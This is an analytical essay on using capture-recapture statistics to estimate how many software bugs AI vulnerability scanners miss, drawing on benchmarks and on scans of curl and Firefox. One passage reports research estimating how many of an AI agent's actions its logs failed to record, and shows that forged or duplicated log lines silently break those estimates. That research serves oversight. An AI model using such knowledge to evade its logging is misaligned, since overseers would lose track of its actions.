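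One AI run can report many bugs, so dividing f1, the number of bugs that only one run found, by the number of runs estimates how many new bugs the next run will find. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard bugs, five identical finders leave an average of 16.7 such bugs. The estimate is 16.7 / 5, or 3.3 new bugs, and a sixth run would find 3.0 on average. With only two runs, the estimate is 12.5 and the true average is 5.7. The estimates are too high because the formula gives the average number of new bugs found by the last run, and the next run finds fewer on average, with a large drop when there have been only two runs.

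Lee and Böhme's counting method gives the chance that the next run finds at least one new bug. If one of ten runs finds six bugs that no other run found, and the other nine find no unique bugs, the next run should find 0.6 new bugs on average but has about a 10% chance of finding any.

These figures can help a maintainer decide whether to pay for another run. At $300 a run, 3.3 expected new bugs would cost about $90 each, before anyone has confirmed them. But ten runs are too few to show that the risk is low. When no species has appeared exactly once, Lee and Böhme set the number of such species to one to avoid an estimate of zero, so the estimate from ten runs is never below 10%. Getting below 1 in 1,000 would take more than 1,000 runs, whereas AFL ran that many inputs on libjpeg-turbo in under a second.

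Even a very low figure would apply only to the finder that produced it. Böhme points out that a fuzzer's estimates hold only for the inputs it can generate. An attacker who reads the code or uses a different model may easily find a bug that random changes would trigger once in a trillion inputs. The number of bugs then matters again, because the program with 10,000 rare bugs gives that attacker a hundred times as many targets as the one with 100. A maintainer can test for this by running a different kind of finder on the same snapshot. If the first finder's estimate was close to zero and the second still finds many new bugs, the estimate is a poor guide to what an attacker could find.

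## AI finders run on the same unchanged code

When several AI finders scan the same frozen snapshot, no bugs are fixed between scans, so a small overlap in their findings must come from the finders or from the way their reports were matched. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026. Some repeat one model's scan, which shows how much of a single bug list is due to chance. Others compare different models, which is closer to the situation of a maintainer using two finders.

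### Repeated scans by one model

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) reports 300 scans of ten small JavaScript web applications. Fifty scans used Snyk Code, a conventional scanner that applies fixed rules. The other 250 used five configurations of Claude models, and each configuration scanned every application five times with the same prompt. All the authors work for Snyk, which sells Snyk Code. The reference list used for scoring is Snyk Code's own 44 findings, so the scanner's perfect score shows only that it produced the same findings every time.

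The models also reported 161 findings outside the list. Two reports counted as one finding if they had the same vulnerability type, file and line.

| Runs that reported the finding, out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings outside the reference list | 80 | 24 | 23 | 12 | 22 |

The full form of Chao's lower bound gives 161 + 4/5 × 80² / (2 × 24), or about 268, which implies at least 107 findings that no run produced. But the 161 is a sum over five configurations, so an issue that all five reported counts five times. The next table separates the configurations. Chao's bound requires the number of findings seen twice, which the paper does not give for each configuration, but the first-order jackknife requires only the number seen once.

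| Claude configuration | Findings outside the list | Seen in one run | Seen in all five | Jackknife estimate | Listed findings matched (of 44) | Matched in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 6 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 26 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 36 | 17 | 6 | 50 | 35 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 60 | 37 | 5 | 90 | 36 | 29 |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 54 | 25 | 5 | 74 | 36 | 29 |

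A sixth run of Sonnet 4.6 Medium should add about 7 new reports (37/5), while a sixth run of Opus 4.6 Medium should add none.

If we take the reference list's entries as real bugs, we can check such estimates against a known total. Opus 4.6 Medium matched the same 25 findings in every run. None appeared only once, so the jackknife and Chao's bound would both put the total at 25, although the list has 44. (The paper gives this configuration's recall as 68%, not 57%, probably because it averages over applications.) The five configurations together had 5 × 44 = 220 findings to match. They matched 158 at least once and missed 62 in all five runs. At most 24 of the 158 can have appeared in only one run, so the first-order jackknife would add at most 19 to the 158.

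Tal and colleagues stress that 85% of the findings that matched the reference list appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the others. Part of that difference comes from the matching rules. A report matched the list if it named the right type of vulnerability, even if it pointed to a different line, but a report outside the list counted as a new finding whenever the line changed.

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scanned real software. Six models searched four WordPress plugins, each with one publicly known vulnerability. Each model used five prompts on every plugin, and ran all 20 combinations in each of three rounds. Two of the researchers counted a scan as a success if its report gave the right vulnerability type, entry point and parameter.

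A model can have the same success rate in every round while succeeding on different combinations. Qwen 3.5 succeeded on 7 of the 20 combinations in every round, but half of its combinations had mixed results, so it can have solved at most three in all rounds. Gemini 3.1 was the most consistent model, getting the same result every time on 19 of the 20. Its success rates imply that it solved nine combinations in all three rounds, one in two rounds, and ten never. The estimators rely on differences between rounds, and no combination was solved exactly once, so they would again estimate that nothing was missing when half was.

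### False alarms and missed matches

The 161 extra findings in the Snyk benchmark are a mix of false alarms, real bugs that the scanner missed and remarks outside its scope, and Tal and colleagues did not sort them all. They describe one false alarm that every configuration raised in every run, a database flaw in a mock function that never touches a database. A model can therefore repeat a finding consistently and still be wrong. Every run on another application reported a database flaw that was missing from the list and is probably real. If each configuration named the same line each time, these two issues account for ten of the 22 findings seen in all five runs.

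The effect of false alarms on Chao's bound depends on how often they recur.

| Which of the 161 findings are false | Real findings seen | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 268 |
| 40 of the 80 seen once | 121 | 148 |
| All 80 seen once | 81 | 81 |
| 12 of the 24 seen twice | 149 | 362 |
| 10 of the 22 seen in all five runs | 151 | 258 |
| Half of every group | 80.5 | 134 |

False alarms seen once inflate the bound most, because the formula squares the number of findings seen once. Forty of them would raise the bound from 148 to 268. False alarms seen twice lower it, because the number of findings seen twice is in the denominator. A model's random mistakes will mostly appear once, so they are more likely to raise the bound than lower it. A false alarm seen three or more times raises the bound by only one, so a reviewer who cannot check all 161 findings should start with the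 104 seen once or twice.

Missed matches have a similar effect. Suppose ten of the 80 findings seen once are really five bugs, each reported in two runs at slightly different lines. Merging them would lower the bound from 268 to 224. In a post about the benchmark, Snyk (2026) acknowledges that grouping reports differently would change the percentages and says it plans to add an independent answer key.

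*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* includes a cleaner example, because the true number of bugs is known. Its researchers collected 48 reports in which five models reproduced ten known bugs. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each reproduced all ten. Fuzzing tools often match crashes by call stack, the chain of functions running when the program crashed. Matched this way, the two models' reports have only five bugs in common, so the two-list formula gives 10 × 10 / 5 = 20 bugs, twice the true number.

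The benchmark instead treats two reports as one bug if a single minimal fix would stop both. An AI judge applying this rule matched all 48 reports correctly. The test did not include different bugs that crash in similar ways, so it cannot measure how often the judge wrongly merges different bugs. In the benchmark's later experiments, human reviewers undid seven of the judge's 70 merges and added seven others. Those errors cancel out in the bug count, but they could still put a bug on the wrong finder's list.

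### Seven models on the Windows kernel

In the benchmark's main experiment, seven models searched the same build of 12 Windows kernel components. Each model had one campaign per component, making 84 campaigns across all models, with a limit of three million output tokens. GPT-6 Sol found 116 bugs, Claude Opus 5 found 56, Grok 4.7 found 25, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19, Kimi K3 found 15, GLM 5.3 found 13 and GPT-6 Luna found 4.

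These counts are enough to rank Sol above Opus without knowing how many bugs they share. McNemar's test uses only the bugs that one finder found and the other missed, and Sol leads by 60 on those whatever the overlap. The evidence is weakest if they share none, and even then chance would produce a split as uneven as 116 to 56 less than once in 10,000 trials. For closer pairs, the overlap matters. If all of DeepSeek's 19 bugs are among Grok's 25, the split is 6 to 0, and chance would produce one that uneven about 3% of the time. If they share none, the split is 25 to 19, and chance would produce one that uneven about 45% of the time.

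Sol's lead also comes entirely from three of the 12 components, where it found 99 bugs and Opus found 39. Each found 17 in total on the other nine, so these results give no reason to prefer Sol for code unlike those three. Counts vary by chance between campaigns too. In three repeat runs of Sol with the same tools, the highest and lowest counts differed by up to 21% of the average. The other models had no repeat runs.

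Estimating the total is harder because duplicates among the 248 bugs were removed only within each model's results. The researchers matched bugs across models only for the 110 that still crashed a Windows build released nine months later. Those 110 were 70 different bugs, of which 54 were each found by only one model and 16 by two or more. The paper doesn't give the overlap for each pair of models or the number of bugs that exactly two models found, so a two-list estimate for Sol and Opus is impossible.

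Some estimates are still possible for the bugs that survived those nine months of updates:

- The first-order jackknife needs only the 54 bugs found once, and gives 70 + 54 × 6/7, or 116.
- Sol found 46 of the 70 bugs, so the other six models found the remaining 24 plus any they share with Sol. They can share at most 16, which gives a two-list estimate of 46 × 40 / 16 = 115. A smaller overlap would give a higher estimate.
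- The 16 shared bugs account for 56 finds, and no bug can have more than seven. At most 11 can therefore have had exactly two, and Chao's lower bound is at least 184. The bound assumes equally good finders, though, and these models found between 1 and 46 of the surviving bugs each.

The researchers then ran 120 more campaigns with Sol, giving it different analysis tools and a smaller budget. These brought the number of different surviving bugs to 146, well above the earlier estimates of 115 and 116. Sol found 125 of the 146 in the experiments with different tools, and 49 of those were among the original 70. That gives an estimated total of 70 × 125 / 49, or about 179 bugs. This is probably too low as well, because one set of 12 campaigns belongs to both lists, which inflates the overlap.

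Microsoft's own fixes provide a different kind of second list. Updates over the nine months fixed 228 known vulnerabilities in these components, and the seven models had found 58 of them, or 25%. If the models found the same share of the bugs that Microsoft did not fix, the 70 unfixed bugs they found imply about 275 unfixed bugs in total. This estimate is higher than the ones from AI lists alone, as expected if the models tend to find the same bugs. It may also be too high, because Microsoft evidently fixed the severe bugs first and the 25% may not apply to the mild ones that remain. Only 10 of the models' 64 findings in the two most severe classes still crashed the later build, compared with 50 of the 70 in the mildest class.

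### Whether different models share blind spots

*PROBE* has much longer lists. Ten models searched copies of 20 repositories frozen on 1 January 2025. The answer key was 2,457 bugs in those copies that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An AI judge counted two reports as a match if fixing the root cause of either would also fix the other. In a test, the judge found 65 or 66 of 67 matches that experts had confirmed and added at most one false match. Errors of that size would change a two-list estimate by only a few percent.

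No model found more than 21% of the maintainers' bugs, but a panel of AI judges confirmed as real 84% of the models' other reports that it checked. Dividing a model's number of reports by the share of the maintainers' bugs it found gives a two-list estimate of the total number of bugs in all 20 repositories. The last column multiplies this estimate by the share of the model's reports that the panel judged real, which was 64–73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark and 89–95% for the other models it checked.

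| Model | Reports | Share of maintainers' bugs found | Two-list estimate | Without false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,019 | 15.2% | 33,000 | 29,000–31,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (medium effort) | 2,774 | 7.6% | 36,500 | 32,000–35,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) | 8,285 | 20.8% | 39,800 | 35,000–38,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 7.9% | 43,900 | 28,000–32,000 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 15.9% | 52,700 | 34,000–38,000 |

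False reports explain most of the disagreement between models. Without them, all five estimates lie between 28,000 and 38,000. These estimates could still share an error, because they all use the maintainers as the second finder. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the models' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a supported kind of input (18% against 8%). This difference makes the overlap too small and the estimates too high. *PROBE* separately forecasts, from the pace of fixes, that maintainers will fix 7,200 to 9,400 of the bugs within ten years. That figure excludes real bugs that nobody ever fixes.

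Using another AI run as the second list, instead of the maintainers' fixes, would greatly lower the estimate. Among bugs of the same type, two runs of Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as they did with the maintainers' fixes. If that ratio held overall, each run would rediscover about 48% of the other's findings, and the two-list estimate would be about 5,800 instead of 36,500. Yet a single high-effort run of Sol produced more than 7,000 reports that were probably real. For the same code and model, the estimate is therefore certainly too low when the second list is another AI run and probably too high when it is the maintainers' fixes. The ratio of 6.3 also shows that sorting bugs by type does not remove the dependence between runs.

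All ten models reported a similar mix of bug types, quite different from the maintainers' mix. This fits the idea that AI finders share blind spots, but two models could report the same types of bug and still find different individual bugs.

Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2026), in *QuiLL*, compared models on individual bugs. Five models, including GPT-4 and the small Llama 3 8B, read code containing 15 known vulnerabilities and had to say whether it was vulnerable and why. The models largely succeeded on the same vulnerabilities. At least three were easy for nearly every model, and at least three others were not correctly explained by any model. Safdar and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the training data. The simpler explanation is that some bugs are hard for any finder, and the study had no human reviewers or fuzzers to rule that out. It presents the overlap as a heatmap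 without counts, so the results can't be used in a capture-recapture formula. All five models are also now old.

David and Gervais (2026) report counts from a smaller test in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They chose six publicly documented bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for finding vulnerabilities, and gave three other models the files containing them. Each model had three attempts per bug, 18 in all, and a person checked whether it had found the intended bug, including its location, cause, trigger and impact.

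| Bugs | GPT-5.5 | "Claude Opus 4.7" | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bug | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Another bug | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The other four | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 5 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The Claude model found only one bug, which GPT-5.5 found every time. The two-list formula therefore gives an estimate of 2 × 1 / 1 = 2 bugs, but there were six. GPT-5.5 also found a third bug while looking for a different one, and counting it raises the estimate to 3. With so few bugs, this is more an illustration than a measurement.

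The evidence for the ranking is also weak. If the two models were equally good and all attempts were independent, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 18% of the time. The identifier that David and Gervais give for "Claude Opus 4.7" is dated May 2025 and appears to belong to the original Claude Opus 4. If so, the test compared GPT-5.5 with a much older model than Claude Opus 4.7.

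In the WordPress study, one of the four known vulnerabilities similarly went unreported in all 90 attempts by six models. A two-list estimate from any pair of these models would leave it out. Adding a different kind of finder would not necessarily help, since the conventional scanner Semgrep missed all four.

### Direct uses of the estimators on AI output

Hirashima's VSAT, a 2026 method for AI security audits, applies capture-recapture within a single audit. According to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), VSAT estimates how complete the audit is by treating each of several "lenses", or perspectives, as a capture. Specialised lenses would raise the estimated total number of vulnerabilities and shared blind spots would lower it, so the errors could cancel and produce a plausible total by luck.

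Theodoro also cites a study that used several AI judges to find labelling errors in data. The study's intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a simple count.

One test outside security compared a search's results with a complete record of the correct answers. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* examines a largely AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Volunteers were deleting parts that nothing else used, so the researchers counted how often one file uses a definition or theorem from another. In 1,000 randomly chosen modules, the compiled files recorded 74,660 such uses. A simple text search reported 14,704, of which 12,025 were real.

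Treating the two as separate lists gives an estimate of 74,660 × 14,704 / 12,025, or about 91,300, which is 22% too high. The usual 95% interval, 90,654 to 91,930, is far above the true number. It is narrow because the lists are long, and it accounts for chance but not for false matches. A maintainer with thousands of AI reports could likewise get a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

A better text search, which found 45% of the uses instead of 16%, gave an estimate 14% too high. The estimate improved only because the search returned fewer false matches. The researchers point out that this was inevitable, because one list was complete and correct, so only the other list's precision could affect the estimate. For the same reason, the experiment could not reveal any harm from shared blind spots, since a complete list has none. Testing for that harm would require comparing two incomplete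 text searches, which the researchers left for later.

Theodoro's own experiments do use incomplete lists. They estimate how many of an AI agent's actions none of its logs recorded, while a separate program keeps the true count. In simulations with three logs, the 95% intervals contained the true count about 95% of the time when exact identifiers linked the records. When Theodoro instead matched records by what the action did, as people match bug reports, this coverage fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in another. Errors shared by all the logs lowered coverage further. Duplicating 5% of the lines in all three logs reduced it to 9%, and adding 5% forged lines reduced it to zero. When records of certain actions were a fifth more likely to go missing, coverage fell to 19%, but the intervals hardly widened and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

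The final experiment used real software faults instead of simulated losses. Theodoro killed and restarted the programs that relayed two kinds of activity log, and also recorded the state of the system after the agents had finished. With all three records, the interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. Another 23 runs failed integrity checks, and counting them as misses lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, so the improvement came from adding the state record, which did not depend on the relays. For a maintainer with lists from two similar AI models, the nearest equivalent to that record would be a list from a fuzzer or a human reviewer working on the same snapshot.

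## AI scans of live projects, one after another

Between AI scans of a live project, developers fix bugs, and the finders, their budgets and sometimes the definition of a vulnerability change too. Two projects, the data-transfer program curl and the browser Firefox, have published enough about their 2026 scans for outsiders to try the estimators on real sequences of scans.

### curl from May to November 2026

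curl runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about the vulnerability reports it receives. By May 2026 the project had scanned its code with tools from the companies AISLE and ZeroPath and with OpenAI's Codex Security. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, these scans led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities that received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws.

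On 6 May, Stenberg received a report from a Mythos Preview scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code, run by someone with access to the model. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities.

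Stenberg published his post about the scan on 11 May, and AISLE (2026) believes it set off a wave of further searching. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May curl was getting more than one vulnerability report a day, twice the 2025 rate. An engineer from Trail of Bits then spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and found 22 issues. Curl had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) sent *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Version 8.21.0, released on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl. AISLE had found six of them, and the next most successful AI-powered organisation had found three.

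| When | Finder | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security | Unknown (200–300 fixes) | Probably 12 or more |
| May | Mythos Preview | 5 | 1 |
| Early June | Trail of Bits engineer | 22 | 1 |
| Late August | AISLE | 29 | 6 |
| October release | AISLE audit | Unknown | 18 |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 |

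The table leaves out most of the people searching for vulnerabilities. The archive *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* reports that 81 vulnerabilities had been confirmed in 2026 by November.

curl's releases provide a simple test of the removal estimate, which infers the original number of bugs from how fast the catch falls. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities and the next one, on 2 September, fixed nine. The estimate is 18² / (18 − 9) = 36, so nine should have remained. Six weeks later, *curl 8.23.0* fixed 24.

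The catch had fallen for reasons unrelated to the number of bugs left. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and only seven arrived in the first week after it reopened, according to Stenberg's (2026) weekly emails, beginning with *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026*. AISLE then improved its system and audited all the code, and that audit accounted for 18 of October's 24. Each release also contained about 500 commits (recorded changes), some of which may have added new bugs.

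### Whether Mythos was an advance

After the May scan, Stenberg suggested that earlier tools had produced more fixes because they "had many more and easier bugs to find". He also suggested that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, since he saw no sign in the report that it was noticeably better at finding problems than earlier tools.

The first reading is the order effect, and it undermines the obvious argument for the second. In the earlier example, finder B had one and a half times finder A's recall but found fewer bugs when it scanned second. So one confirmed vulnerability for Mythos, against a dozen or more for the tools that scanned first, is little evidence of which is better.

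Later discoveries allow a stricter test. curl's vulnerability table shows that all 18 flaws fixed in June were already in version 8.20.0, which came out a week before the Mythos report. The scan had at least 18 vulnerabilities to find and found one, or 6%. Three of the 17 it missed were memory errors, a class in which the report said it had found nothing. One of those was in authentication code, which the report listed as covered. Another of the 17 had been in curl since 2001. (A removal estimate from a dozen finds followed by one would have given a total of 13, with none left.)

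A shortage of bugs therefore cannot explain the low count, though a shortage of easy bugs might. The 18 were the total found by everyone who searched curl over about two months, and the Trail of Bits engineer also found only one in a week. Stenberg's statement that he saw no evidence of a large advance holds up. But the scan is not good evidence that Mythos was no better than earlier tools, because nobody ran them on the same code with the same effort.

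AISLE, by contrast, saw the June release as further evidence that its system can outperform those of researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It was credited with six vulnerabilities, compared with one for researchers using Anthropic's models and one for those using OpenAI's. If two finders were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 about one time in eight. The credits are also weak evidence for comparing models, because AISLE's figures cover only 11 of the 18 flaws. Some of the other seven may well have come from people using the same Anthropic and OpenAI models, since Stenberg wrote in the autumn that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

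### An empty list and 29 new reports

On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its own system and reported 29 issues (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Within days, curl's team had accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities. By AISLE's account, one of the 29 was a false alarm and the rest were valid minor bugs.

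Fort calls the comparison unusually clean because Stenberg had published the two earlier tools' zero results before AISLE began. It is strong evidence that bugs remained after two capable finders had stopped finding new ones.

The result is weaker evidence about recall. curl's maintainers had already fixed the bugs that Mythos and Codex Security reported earlier, so those tools' zeros measure only what another run would add. The maintainers had also fixed AISLE's earlier finds, and nobody knows which tool lost a larger share of the bugs it could have found. In August, a maintainer choosing which tool to run next would still have been right to choose AISLE.

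The removal estimate fails on AISLE's results. Its successive catches were five CVEs in 2025, six in the June release, six in September and 18 in October. Two catches of six make the formula divide by zero, and six followed by 18 gives an estimate of −3. An unchanged finder would normally catch fewer bugs each time as fewer remained, but AISLE was improving its system between scans and put more work into the last one.

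### curl raises the bar for a vulnerability

OSS Scanner is an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. curl joined at the end of October, and on 5 November the service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), Anthropic does not seem to say officially which model the service uses or how often it rescans a project.

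curl's maintainers confirmed five of the 45. They judged another 36 to be real bugs with no security significance, and three not to be bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

By then Stenberg and the other maintainers had started to raise the requirements for a low-severity vulnerability. AI finders were reporting strange combinations of options that no real application was likely to use, and the team now more often treats these as ordinary bugs. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of vulnerability reports had turned out to be "just a bug", compared with 80% of OSS Scanner's reports. At 43%, the maintainers would have confirmed about 22 of the 45 instead of five.

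The new bar may not be the only reason OSS Scanner has 17 fewer vulnerabilities, because Stenberg also thinks the service is too quick to call bugs vulnerabilities. The two explanations can't be separated without grading old and new reports by the same rule. Until someone does that, November's five vulnerabilities should not be combined in a formula with August's six or May's one. Counting all real problems, whether or not they are vulnerabilities, would avoid much of this difficulty. By that count, 41 of OSS Scanner's 45 claims and 28 of AISLE's 29 were correct, though many of the problems hardly matter to users.

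Counts also don't show how serious a find is. The most serious of the year came in September, when an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a memory error that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. curl rated it high severity, the first such rating since 2023, and shortened its release cycle by two weeks to ship the fix.

### Firefox: 22 vulnerabilities, then 271

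In early 2026, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox for two weeks. As Aggarwal and Singh, of HackerOne, recount in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, it filed 112 reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed 22 CVEs. In April, Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found. The removal estimate is

22² / (22 − 271) = −1.9.

The estimated total is negative, so the two searches cannot have had equal recall. Any total of at least 293 is consistent with the number of bugs each search found. If Firefox had 500 such bugs at the start, the first search found 4% of them and the second found 57% of the rest. If it had 5,000, the shares were 0.4% and 5%.

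Other things changed besides the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that its engineers fixed the bugs Anthropic first reported, then built their own harness, the software that directs a model's search and lets it run tests.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Harness | Anthropic's | Mozilla's, built on its fuzzing systems |
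| Effort | Two weeks | Many parallel jobs, total unknown |
| Code covered | About 6,000 C++ files | Files and functions chosen by staff and automated signals |
| Unit counted | CVEs | Individual bugs |
| Result | 22 | 271 |

Mozilla credits both more capable models and much better techniques for directing them. Its April figures come closest to separating the two effects. Besides the 271, Mozilla fixed 111 bugs it had found internally. Mythos found about 37 of these in the same pipeline, but they were fixed in other releases. Other models in that pipeline found about 37 more, and the rest came from fuzzing and other methods. In total, the pipeline produced about 308 fixes with Mythos and 37 with other models. The gap is large, but Mozilla does not say how long each model ran. It had also used Opus 4.6 in the pipeline before Mythos, so some of the bugs that Opus could find were probably gone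 by April.

The unit of counting matters even more for Firefox than for curl, because Mozilla groups internally discovered bugs under shared CVEs. Three of these shared CVEs for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. In *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, SecurityWeek inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor, because the advisory credited only three CVEs to Claude. Mozilla later reported that it had rated 180 of the 271 high in severity, and that the three credited CVEs were for bugs Anthropic had sent months earlier. Using the credited CVEs as the second catch would have given an estimate of 22² / (22 − 3), or about 25 bugs in total, which would have implied that all of them had already been found.

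The harness may also help explain why Mythos found 271 bugs in Firefox and one vulnerability in curl. Mozilla's system writes and runs test cases to check suspected bugs. In the curl scan, described in its report as "hand-driven analysis", models read the source code and each candidate was checked by a further reading. Firefox is also a much more varied program than curl, so the results would probably differ even with the same harness.

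### HackerOne's 8,000 vulnerabilities

In an April 2026 post, Aggarwal and Singh use the removal estimate to argue that software vulnerabilities are so dense that fixing them one at a time hardly helps. They imagine two penetration-testing teams that attack the same target in turn. The first finds 80 vulnerabilities and the second finds 60, so the estimated total is 80² / (80 − 60) = 320. They also imagine an AI system that finds 800 on its first pass and 720 on its second, which gives 800² / (800 − 720) = 8,000. The second total is 25 times the first, and they conclude that AI has revealed vulnerabilities that already existed.

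All four catches are invented, so the calculation is not evidence about any real program. It is also extremely sensitive to the second catch.

| Second pass finds | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 680 | 5,333 |
| 700 | 6,400 |
| 720 | 8,000 |
| 740 | 10,667 |
| 760 | 16,000 |
| 780 | 32,000 |
| 800 | No estimate |
| 820 | −32,000 |

Lockwood and Schneider's formula gives a standard error of about 3,500 for these catches. The rough 95% interval runs from about 1,000 to 15,000, and its lower end is below the 1,520 vulnerabilities already found. The implied recall is 10% per pass, and they consider two-pass estimates quite unreliable when recall per pass is 20% or less.

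Real teams working one after another would add larger errors. Two penetration-testing teams rarely have the same skills, and an AI system may get a new model between passes. If the program had 2,000 vulnerabilities and the first pass found 40% of them, a better second pass that found 60% of the rest would also produce catches of 800 and 720. False alarms also distort the estimate, because nobody fixes them and the second pass can report them again. If 400 of the findings in each pass were false, the real catches would be 400 and 320, and the estimate based on those would be 2,000.

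The formula also requires someone to fix the first 800 before the second pass, or at least to exclude them from its count. Aggarwal and Singh mainly complain that companies find vulnerabilities much faster than they can fix them. If none of the 800 had been fixed and the second pass reported everything it found, each pass would report about 800 and the formula would give no useful answer.

Their conclusion also counts against the method. If the human teams and the AI system searched the same code, the first estimate of 320 was too low by a factor of 25, even though the catches behind it looked ordinary. The human teams would have missed nearly all the bugs. Nothing in the AI system's catches rules out the same mistake.

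Vulnerabilities may still be dense, and the 271 Firefox bugs support that view better than the invented numbers do. Aggarwal and Singh also cite a test in which Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox bugs into working exploits twice and Mythos 181 times. They call this a difference in "capture capability", but the bugs had already been found, so the result is not evidence of how many remain.

### Duplicate reports as accidental overlap

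Live projects do get some overlap from duplicate reports of bugs that are still open, and AI has made such duplicates common. Douglas Bagnall works on Samba, which lets different operating systems share files. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs had more than one report.

In the same email discussion, the Linux maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel bugs within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Neither gave a figure, so a rough calculation is possible for Samba but not for Linux.

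Suppose Samba has 90 valid bugs, 60 with one report and 30 with exactly two. Chao's lower bound, in its short form, is

90 + 60² / (2 × 30) = 150,

or 1.67 times the number found. The answer depends on Bagnall's "maybe". If a quarter of the bugs had two reports, the bound would be 2.1 times the number found, and if half did, 1.25 times. It also depends on how many reports each duplicated bug had. If 15 of the 30 had three or more, only 15 would count as seen twice, and the bound would rise to 210.

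Fixes push the estimate up, because some bugs with one report would have had two if they had stayed open. Suppose this is true of 15 of the 60 Samba bugs with one report. Without the fixes, 45 bugs would have had one report and 45 would have had two, and the bound would have been about 113 instead of 150.

Shared tools lower the bound. Torvalds blamed the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", and Stenberg's (2026) slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, give the same explanation. Two people who run the same model with similar instructions are more like two runs of one finder than two independent finders. If 20 of Samba's 30 duplicates arose this way and each pair of reports counted as one find, 80 bugs would have one find and 10 would have two, and the bound would rise to 410.

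The same 90 bugs can thus support estimates from 113 to 410, depending on facts that a count of duplicates does not include. Heavy duplication shows that current tools find certain bugs easily, which is a good reason to fix those bugs quickly, but many others may remain.

False alarms would have made the calculation worse. Bagnall remarked that Samba's invalid reports were so far "all invalid in their own ways", so each would look like a bug reported only once, which is the kind of error that raises Chao's bound most.

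### What a project would have to record

curl's public records give the versions in which each flaw first and last appeared, its severity and a link to the original report. curl also names the person credited with finding it. This is enough to work out which known flaws were in a given version, and the answer improves with time. One flaw fixed in October 2026, for example, had been there since version 7.86.0, so it belongs on the list of what the May scan missed.

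However, the records describe the flaws but not the scans, and estimating the total requires both. If each flaw has only one credited finder, the finders' lists cannot overlap. In the June release, AISLE's list of six flaws and everyone else's list of 12 have no overlap, so Chapman's correction gives an estimate of 90 flaws in total. The zero overlap comes from how projects assign credit, so the estimate has little to do with how many bugs curl contains.

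| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact version scanned | Shows which bugs the finder could have found |
| Model, harness, computing budget and files covered | Separates a better finder from a longer or wider search |
| Each finder's full list, including bugs already known | Supplies the overlap |
| Duplicate reports, with their dates and the tools used | Separates independent finds from reruns of one tool |
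| The date of each fix | Shows how long a second finder had to find the bug |
| The verdict on every report and the rule behind it | Allows a recount if the bar for a vulnerability moves |
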